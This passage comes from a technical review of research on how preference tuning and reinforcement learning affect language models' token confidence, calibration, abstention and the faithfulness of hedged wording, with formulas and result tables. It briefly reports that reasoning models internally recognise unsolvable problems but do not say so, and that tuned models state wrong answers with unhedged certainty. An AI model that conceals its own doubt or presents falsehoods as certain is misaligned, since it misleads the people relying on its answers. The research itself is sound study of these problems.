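The slope flattens slowly as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one, because $\beta$, which multiplies the log ratios in the margin, is small. Huang and colleagues mostly used 0.1. If the starting model assigns both answers the same probability, the margin reaches 1 only when the better answer has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the worse one. The slope is then still more than half as steep as at the start.

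Disagreement between graders would stop the growth, but the model could still end up overconfident. If graders prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=0.6$, so $m\approx0.41$. With $\beta=0.1$, this makes A about $e^{4.05}\approx57$ times as probable as B. If these are the only two answers, the model's token confidence in A is 98%.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that when a model doesn't know a fact, the probability of its top token must approach 1. The loss alone doesn't guarantee this, because the margin can also widen when the worse answer loses probability to a third answer. The argument also covers only the training pairs, so experiments are needed to show whether the overconfidence spreads to other questions.

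### Where the confidence forms

To find where in the network the confidence arises, the researchers read a provisional prediction from every layer, as DoLa does. In Mistral 7B, the gap between the raw scores of the top two tokens stayed near zero for the first 26 of 32 layers, then rose above 4. If these were the only two tokens, a gap of 4 would give the leading one 98% of the probability.

Confident right answers showed this late jump too, so it isn't a sign of error. The sample included only answers that ended with at least 95% confidence, so every answer had to develop a large gap somewhere. After ten passes of DPO, the model's activations still contained information about which answers were wrong. Simple classifiers that read them at layers 16 and 24 separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79.

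The five defences from the earlier section on decoding, including DoLa, made little difference to the confident errors. The limit of about 8% applies under Huang and colleagues' requirement that each defence keep at least 97% of the right answers. In a larger comparison on four models, DoLa removed 2 to 6% of the confident errors, while running the models again with no defence removed 0.5 to 4%.

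Prompting had a much larger effect on one model when the researchers ignored this condition. Telling Qwen3 8B to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident removed 75% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers. That is a large loss, especially since confident right answers are much more common than confident errors in normal use. Still, the result shows that this model could abstain somewhat selectively despite its inflated token confidence.

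### A bounded margin

Huang and colleagues propose a cap on the margin in the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(m, M_{\max})\bigr), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's prediction for the first token, and $\ln|V|$ is the maximum entropy for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. Once a pair's margin passes the cap, the loss is flat and no longer pushes the answers apart. With $M_0=3.8$ and $\gamma=1$, the cap is 3.8 when $H$ is zero and 1.4 when $H$ is at its maximum, so training stops widening the margin sooner on unfamiliar questions.

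The test used the tuned version of Mistral 7B, which initially made 1,615 confident errors. The table shows the results after repeated passes through 3,000 preference pairs.

| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, bounded | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
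| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The reported 35.3% cut in confident errors was measured after eight passes; after one pass, the cut was 2.4%. By the eighth pass, ordinary DPO had also lost accuracy, so a developer who monitored accuracy would probably have stopped earlier. The method mostly prevents further damage rather than undoing the effects of earlier training, since even 1,480 confident errors is at least 15 times the base model's count. Its ECE also rose over the ten passes, from 0.279 to 0.363, but stayed below that of ordinary DPO.

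The cap may help more with ranking answers. Among answers above the 95% threshold, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 after bounded training and 0.56 after ordinary DPO. The bounded model was also at least as accurate as the ordinary DPO model at every number of passes tested, so in this experiment reducing overconfidence did not reduce factuality.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

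*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon, compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 models of three sizes. Both methods used the same 500 examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to output the right option immediately, while RLVR let it reason first and rewarded it if its final choice was right. The paper measured confidence as the probability of the token that stated the choice. These are the 8B model's results on its two training tasks, answering common-sense questions and flagging unsafe content.

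| Training | Accuracy, common sense | ECE, common sense | Accuracy, moderation | ECE, moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| RLVR | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| RLVR with a calibration term | 82.4% | 0.106 | 88.5% | 0.071 |

The overconfidence here was present before RLVR. The starting models, which seem to have been assistants already, had near-certain confidence in nearly every answer, and RLVR didn't change that. ECE fell because accuracy rose, leaving fewer errors at near-certain confidence.

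The researchers then tested what the confidence meant by replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched its choice in 92 to 100% of cases and remained almost certain. The probability of the final token therefore shows how clearly the reasoning points to an option, but gives little indication of whether the reasoning is sound.

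This makes the comparison with supervised fine-tuning less clear. The supervised models were better calibrated, but they also answered without reasoning, so either the training method or the lack of reasoning could be responsible. The result for base models that reason step by step suggests reasoning matters. For a model that reasons, agreement between separately sampled answers would be a better test of confidence than the probability of the last token.

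Yaldiz and colleagues also explain that RLVR has no well-calibrated replies to reinforce, because about 95% or more of the starting models' sampled replies put over 99% probability on the chosen option. Even if well-calibrated replies existed, the reward wouldn't favour them, since a right answer gets the same reward at any confidence. The researchers' solution adds a second objective for the final token, which keeps confidence high after a right choice and pushes the options towards equal probability after a wrong one. This reduced ECE by 3 to 8 points compared with plain RLVR, while accuracy changed by less than 3 points in either direction.

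In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar remedy for mathematics and programming. They report that RLVR makes models overconfident in wrong answers, and they prove that the updates that increase accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Their method separates the two objectives. It matches the accuracy of ordinary RLVR and achieves the best calibration of the methods they tested. The conflict therefore seems to come from combining the two goals in one update, and a model can still achieve both.

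### Abstention after post-training

The same training can make a model abstain more often and also raise its token confidence. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the Tülu 3 versions on questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't given. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the models abstain more in most types of question, while RLVR made them abstain less. Yet Huang and colleagues found that all three stages increased confident errors in this family. Tuned models are also somewhat better than base models at expressing uncertainty in words when a prompt asks them to, so a rise in token confidence doesn't mean that a model words its answers less cautiously.

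AbstentionBench combines 20 question sets, which include more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. A language model judges each reply and counts a clear caveat as abstention, so the score covers some hedging as well as refusals. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Tülu's gains may be somewhat inflated, because its training data included examples from one of the question sets. The gains also didn't extend to questions with missing context, where abstention fell sharply after supervised fine-tuning.

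Training for reasoning had a more consistent effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science questions. Both had learned from written examples of reasoning, so training other than reinforcement learning can also reduce abstention.

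Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often expressed doubt, though the final answer left it out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but don't say so. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

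In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They instructed the models in each prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but rewarded only right answers. After training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The other models also declined less often, and most refused almost none of the problems.

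They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model, o3-mini, had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key number. For these, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
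| GSM8K (school maths), accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths), accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths), accuracy | 57% | 50% |

The loss of refusals is therefore largely reversible, although reversing it lowers this model's accuracy by up to 7 points. The amount of data needed varies. The smallest model barely improved with 10% unanswerable problems, but with 30% it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions.

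The 99% score on factual questions looks less impressive without a matching test on answerable ones, because a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. Also, about 13% of the altered problems in a sample were faulty, so training may have rewarded the model for declining some problems it could have solved.

The reward also counts "I don't know" as a mistake whenever the problem has an answer, even if the model can't find it. Training therefore taught the models to identify faulty questions, but did not reward them for saying that they couldn't answer a sound one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead rewards abstention when the model is uncertain, and reports that a moderate reward significantly reduces wrong answers.

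## Tests of whether a model's wording matches its confidence

A model's token confidence can be well calibrated even when every sentence it writes sounds certain. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a measure of this mismatch that compares how certain each claim sounds with how consistent the model is on that claim.

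### The faithfulness score

The score uses two numbers for each claim in a reply. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by the reply. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. A second language model judges both. For a reply with $N$ claims $A_1, \ldots, A_N$, faithfulness is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n)-\text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

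The sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two claims. Suppose all 20 samples agree that Obama is an American politician, 14 agree on 1961, and readers take "possibly" to mean 50%. The gaps are 0 and 0.2, regardless of Obama's real birth year, so $F = 1 - 0.2/2 = 0.9$. Without "possibly", the second gap is 0.3 and $F$ is 0.85. If only 2 of the 20 samples agreed on 1961, the hedged sentence would score 0.8 and the unhedged one 0.55.

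A plain average of these scores favors confident models. A model that never hedges and whose samples agree 90% of the time would average 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore sort replies into ten equal-width bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average the ten results. They call this measure cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. Under cMFG, a model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, and averages 0.5 across all ten.

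Researchers usually read a cMFG of 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges, but other kinds of unrelated wording score higher. If every claim has the same decisiveness $c$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected score is

$$1-\int_0^1 |c-v|\,dv \;=\; 1-\frac{c^2+(1-c)^2}{2}.$$

The score is 0.5 if every answer sounds fully certain ($c=1$), about 0.71 if every answer includes a "probably" that readers take as 69%, and 0.75 if every answer sounds 50% certain. Wording that ignores confidence can't score above 0.75 on average, so a higher score is good evidence that the wording matches the model's confidence. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 could come from a partial match or from hedging every answer.

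cMFG has other weaknesses:

- It leaves out questions that the model declines to answer, so it can't detect a loss of abstention.
- It depends on a judge that reads hedges imperfectly. A 2025 check found that the original judging prompt's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of hedged answers, and a revised prompt reached 0.67.
- It can penalise a consistent admission of ignorance. GPT-4o-Mini replied that the author of *The New Troy* "is uncertain", and nearly all its other samples agreed. The judge treated this as a claim with a confidence of 1.0 and a decisiveness of 0.35, which makes an honest reply look badly worded.
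- Some bins may contain few answers or none. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with a variant, cMFG*, that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and covers only the range of confidence the model actually uses.

### How models score

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models from 2023 and 2024 on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well each model's wording matched its confidence. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The researchers then asked the models to hedge when unsure, with and without worked examples. The score stayed below 0.6 in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, prompt and question set. The highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra.

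A year later, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger test of 16 models on ten datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and other subjects. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and their wording was close to fully decisive even when they were very unsure. For example, when asked who produced the film *Yuva*, GPT-4o-Mini wrongly answered "A.R. Rahman" without a hedge, although its consistency on that answer was only 40%.

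Some of the lowest averages seem to be a side effect of sorting answers into confidence bins. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, where the model judges whether a given answer contains a hallucination. A model that never hedges scores 0.00 if most of the confidence bins contain none of its answers, so the score doesn't necessarily mean that the model's wording is the reverse of its confidence. Without HaluEval, GPT-4o-Mini's average rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and Gemini's from 0.41 to 0.46.

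Four prompts with instructions to express uncertainty helped somewhat. With the best prompt for each dataset, average scores were between 0.50 and 0.62. These averages are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the scores. Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues put the typical range for leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

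### Base models and tuned models

The MetaFaith experiments included two base models and several tuned versions, which gives some evidence about how post-training affects wording. Tülu 3 is built on the Llama base model in the table.

| Model | No instruction | Best prompt for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned by its developer | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 |
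| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned by its developer | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after RLVR | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The developers' tuned models beat their base models in both columns, so post-training doesn't always make wording less faithful, even though it often inflates token confidence. With the best prompts, Tülu 3 also improved slightly at each training stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow instructions to hedge.

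The rise for Tülu 3 is weak evidence, though. With the prompt held fixed, scores rose steadily under only one of the four instructions, from 0.46 to 0.48 to 0.49. Under the simplest instruction, they were 0.46, 0.48 and 0.43. A gain of 0.03 could easily come from choosing the best of several noisy scores.

Without instructions, all three Tülu versions scored below the Llama base model. For the final version, almost all of the drop comes from three multiple-choice tests, where the model was asked for the letter of an option, so the drop may not mean that training made its wording worse. On tests where models write short factual answers, the final version scored higher than the base model, with 0.46 against 0.38 on PopQA and 0.57 against 0.45 on SimpleQA.

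Accuracy wasn't consistently related to how faithful the wording was, either. The correlation between accuracy and cMFG across the tests ranged from −0.61 to 0.52, depending on the model.

### Do calibration methods make wording less faithful?

Liu and colleagues also report that existing calibration methods harm faithfulness. They tested three methods on four models and four datasets, always with a simple instruction to hedge:

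- Temperature scaling rescales the model's probabilities to match its accuracy.
- Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) estimates uncertainty from the tokens that matter most to the answer's meaning.
- Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompts the model to list facts and reflect on them before it gives a confidence.

| Method | cMFG, lowest to highest of 16 results |
|---|---|
| Hedging instruction only | 0.51 to 0.62 |
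| With temperature scaling | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| With FaR | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| With SAR | 0.10 to 0.17 |

Temperature scaling did little harm. It raised the score in eight of the 16 cases, left it unchanged in three and lowered it by at most 0.04 in the other five. The damage appears only under SAR and FaR.

These drops may come from a change in the confidence estimate rather than in the models' wording, since cMFG compares the two. SAR calculates a number from an answer and has no obvious way to alter the hedges in it. An appendix to the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers kept the ordinary answers to PopQA questions but replaced the sampling-based confidence with other estimates. With sequence probability, the three open models scored between 0.09 and 0.11, almost the same as under SAR, even though their wording was unchanged.

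The appendix also defines its sequence-probability score as one minus the probability of the answer, so it measures uncertainty. If the researchers used it as confidence without reversing it, that mistake alone could have produced some very low scores.

FaR is harder to interpret because its prompt makes the model write more before answering, which could change the model's hedging as well as its confidence. One could separate these effects by comparing the decisiveness of answers with and without FaR and measuring confidence by sampling in both cases.

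Even a confirmed drop wouldn't show that factuality interventions make models sound too certain, because SAR, FaR and temperature scaling are mainly meant to improve confidence estimates, not to make a model state fewer falsehoods. A more direct test would be to apply the sampling-based score before and after DoLa, activation steering or factuality fine-tuning.

### Prompts that ask for honest hedges

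The easiest way to make a model's wording match its confidence is to improve the prompt. MetaFaith uses GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write instructions that describe the model as having a precise sense of its own uncertainty. Its most successful instructions also pair phrases with probabilities, such as "almost certain" with 0.92, "probably" with 0.69 and "highly unlikely" with 0.11.

These prompts raised the average cMFG of 14 models from 0.39–0.60 with a simple hedging instruction to 0.63–0.69. The hedges didn't consistently lower accuracy, which changed by between −4 and +8 percentage points. The largest losses and the largest gain were all in open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The prompts instruct models to hedge an answer rather than make it vaguer, but the researchers didn't measure how specific the answers were.

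HaluEval again distorts the averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.00 to 0.68 on that dataset, which accounts for more than half of its average gain. Without HaluEval, its average rises from 0.59 to 0.65 instead of from 0.53 to 0.65.

In a test of four models on PopQA, prompts that included the list of phrases but did not mention self-awareness achieved between about half and four fifths of the full improvement.

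It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from hedging uncertain answers in particular. All the averages are below 0.75, so a model could reach them by hedging everything. Three graduate students compared sets of answers to 120 examples and chose MetaFaith's over those from the simple instruction 83% of the time. They saw three sampled answers from each version, so they could notice when a model sounded sure but kept changing its answer. Their preference makes blanket hedging a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

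Yona and colleagues also tried telling models to give a less specific answer when they were unsure of the details. This did not improve faithfulness, and scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54.

### Training models on their own hedged answers

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method from Eikema and colleagues, adds hedges to a model's own sampled answers and trains the model on the hedged answers. One version puts the hedge inside the answer sentence, and the other appends a sentence such as "It is likely." The table shows the results for OLMo2 13B, which was trained only on PopQA questions.

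| Version | cMFG, PopQA | cMFG, Natural Questions | cMFG, TriviaQA | Accuracy, PopQA | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original, told to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

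The version with woven hedges scored above 0.75 on all three tests, so its wording must carry some information about its confidence. Randomly shuffling its PopQA hedges among the answers would score only about 0.63 by the earlier formula, which supports this. The other two models, OLMo2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, scored 0.79 and 0.71 on PopQA.

Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points compared with the original model under its ordinary prompt, and by 1.8 to 6.9 points compared with the original model prompted to hedge. The training isn't designed to make answers less specific, since it only adds a hedge to a claim the model has already made.

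Training with woven hedges also greatly reduced unmarked errors. The original model got about 76% of PopQA questions wrong and rarely hedged. The trained model called only 1.8% of its answers "certain" and used a weaker phrase for nearly all the rest, so at most a few per cent of its answers can have been unmarked errors.

The phrases for low confidence work less well. The training data attached "impossible" to any answer with a consistency of 10% or less, and the trained model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its answers on PopQA. One sample read: "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Someone who asked who directed the film would learn only that a name they hadn't mentioned is very unlikely to be right. It would be clearer to abstain or to say "my best guess is Roger Michell, but I'm very unsure". The accuracy figures miss this problem because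 they count a reply as right if it contains the reference answer anywhere, even in a sentence that calls the answer impossible.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, used similar training but tried to match hedges to accuracy. They worked with Gemini 1.0, which Google released in 2023:

1. The model wrote four answers to each training question.
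2. It then judged whether each answer was true. The probability it gave to "true", as a share of the total for "true" and "false", served as its confidence.
3. The researchers corrected these numbers with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to actual accuracy that never slopes downwards. This took up to 2,000 questions with known answers.
4. They turned each corrected number into a phrase, added it to the answer and fine-tuned the model on the result.

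The trained models' hedges were well calibrated on new questions from two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and AmbigQA. Hedges placed after the answer worked best. Chaudhry and colleagues think this is because a hedge placed first can influence which answer the model writes. Eikema and colleagues found that hedges woven into the answer worked better than hedges appended to it, but they compared the hedges with the models' consistency instead of their accuracy, and they tested different models.

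Placing the hedge last leaves the answer as specific as before, but Chaudhry and colleagues don't report accuracy before and after training, so it is unknown whether their method makes answers less accurate.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how confident a model's finished replies sound, and reports that it consistently outperforms prompting. The system's results can only be as good as the confidence estimate it starts from. The most robust estimate in the paper's tests came from repeated sampling, which takes a lot of computation.

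### Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one

A model can also deal with doubt by making a less specific claim. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, a 2025 conference paper, built a system that does this in five steps:

1. Llama 3 8B answers the same question 100 times.
2. GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning.
3. Starting from the most common answer, GPT-4o adds the answers closest to it in meaning until the set covers a chosen share of the samples.
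4. GPT-4o writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and, ideally, none of the others.
5. The researchers use questions with known answers to choose how large the share must be.

For instance, when asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kiev, which is wrong. A somewhat larger set gave "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", which is also wrong. A still larger set gave "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which is right.

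The last step uses conformal methods, which provide statistical guarantees without assuming that the model's confidence is accurate. For a share $\lambda$, let $R(\lambda)$ be the error rate on questions like those used for calibration. The procedure picks a $\lambda$ for which

$$P\bigl(R(\lambda)\le\epsilon\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\alpha,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so it doesn't say how likely any particular answer is to be right. It may also fail on questions of a different kind.

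As the required share rose, answers became more accurate but scored steadily lower on a separate measure of informativeness. The small Llama model beat GPT-4o on SimpleQA when its answers were vague enough. The grading was lenient, though, because the grader accepted any relevant answer consistent with the reference, however unspecific.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with abstention. On SimpleQA, the vaguer answers were considerably more accurate than the few answers Llama gave when it was allowed to decline questions. But a correct answer may be too vague to be useful, as "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" would be to someone who needs Litman's birthplace for an encyclopedia.

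The system reduces errors without adding hedges, so none of the remaining errors are marked as uncertain. For example, the phrase "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" sounds as certain as the correct version. A cautious system could make the claim vaguer and also state how likely it is to be true.

### When a model is consistently wrong

Readers can't use faithful wording to spot a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model gives the same false answer in all 20 samples, its measured confidence is 1, so the most faithful wording presents the falsehood as certain. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

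Huang and colleagues found that high-confidence errors are common in tuned models. Training these models to match their wording to their confidence would therefore leave many of their worst errors unhedged.

Because of the same problem, cMFG can miss the harm this report is about. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in half of its samples and adds "possibly", so its wording is faithful. If a factuality intervention then makes it give that wrong answer every time, without a hedge, its wording is still perfectly faithful. A study of an intervention therefore needs to count unhedged errors as well as measure faithfulness.

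Yona and colleagues knew of this limitation when they chose their measure in 2024. They argue that calibration requires a model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones, which is hardest in the cases where a warning matters most. A model that can't do this could be calibrated only by hedging all its answers equally. They also imagine a model that has absorbed a conspiracy theory from its training text and is confident in it. A hedge would make its answer better calibrated but would misreport what the model "believes".

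The hedge would still be better for the reader in that case. It would have to come from something other than the model's consistency, such as training that scores readers' forecasts against the right answers, as Band and colleagues did. Chaudhry and colleagues' correction also uses right answers, but it gives all answers with the same starting score the same corrected score. If a model is equally sure of 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the correction would lower its confidence in all 100 to 80%. Their method also depends on the model's ability to judge its own answers. On TruthfulQA, Gemini's judgements were poorly calibrated even after correction, and the researchers left that test out of their training.

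## Experiments with rewards that credit admitted uncertainty

In theory, a proper scoring rule removes the conflict between factuality and calibration. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by changing what reinforcement learning rewards. Some reward the model for saying "I don't know" instead of guessing wrongly, and others reward it for accurately stating its confidence as a percentage. The resulting models were mostly as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, and they were far better calibrated on questions like those in their training. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar questions, but some models remained badly overconfident on them.

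### A reward for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the penalty rule from the theory section, answering is then worthwhile when the model's confidence is above 50%. For comparison, they trained another version with a two-level reward, which gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions.

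The training algorithm samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group has one wrong answer and one "I don't know". With the two-level reward both score −1, so training favors neither. With the three-level reward the average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely. An abstention scores above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, so the incentive to abstain on a question changes with the model's accuracy on it. The researchers also tried giving extra credit for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all of 256 attempts before training, but this made the results slightly worse.

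They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and also tested it on three question sets it hadn't trained on. The table shows outcomes per 100 questions. The averages and abstentions are calculated from the reported rates.

| Documents supplied | Reward | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: abstained | Other sets: right | Other sets: wrong | Other sets: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
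| No | (untrained) | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 55.9 | 14.6 |
| No | Two-level | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 0.0 |
| No | Three-level | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 28.4 | 21.9 | 49.7 |
| Yes | (untrained) | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 34.0 | 57.6 | 8.4 |
| Yes | Two-level | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Three-level | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 40.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |

Without documents, the two-level reward raised accuracy on CRAG by 2.7 points but wrong answers by 12.7 points, because the model stopped abstaining altogether. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with right answers up 4.7 points and wrong answers up 16.4. This is direct evidence that training for accuracy can produce more false answers, although nobody counted how many of them were hedged.

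The three-level reward gave about 4 fewer right answers than the two-level reward on CRAG, and 6 to 9 fewer on the other sets. Some of the missing answers were presumably lucky guesses, and others were answers the model had good reason to give. The loss is small compared with the drop in errors. On CRAG with documents, the three-level version scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. Larger models also benefited, but less. For Qwen2.5 32B, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27% to 18%.

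Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. A reward of $r$ makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of $(1+r)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The second row has 7.5 fewer wrong answers than the first and only 1.1 fewer right ones. The third has 3.6 fewer wrong answers than the second and 6.1 fewer right ones, so about 63% of the answers given up were right. That is consistent with a threshold moving from 50% to 75%, although each row comes from a separate training run.

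Wei and colleagues don't report ECE, but they found that training raised the model's token confidence further, while fewer of its confident answers were wrong. Like any reward with a single penalty, this one gives the model no reason to hedge its less certain answers.

### A reward for an accurate percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state its confidence $q$ as a number from 0 to 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

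$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only at $q=p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the more probable answer still gets a higher expected reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 if the model states that chance, and one with a 40% chance gets 0.16. Claiming certainty would reduce these rewards to 0.20 and −0.20.

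The point for a right answer is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. The logarithmic score has the same loophole even with the extra point. An honest answer then earns $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%, while nonsense earns zero. Band and colleagues could safely use a log score because theirs depended on the probability that readers gave to the right answer, which nonsense would lower.

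*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward differently. The model states its confidence in an answer, and the system withholds the answer if that confidence is below the user's threshold. Averaging the rescaled penalty score over all thresholds, as in the theory section, gives exactly Damani and colleagues' formula.

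Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, in two experiments. The first used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The second experiment used 15,000 maths problems. "Unfamiliar" in the table means the average over five or six other question sets.

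| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | (untrained) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
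| Maths | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Maths | RLCR after supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in one experiment and fell by 1.6 in the other. The warm-up, which taught the maths model to write better analyses of its uncertainty, gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar questions by a further 7.1 points. Damani and colleagues suspect that this supervised stage made the model forget other skills.

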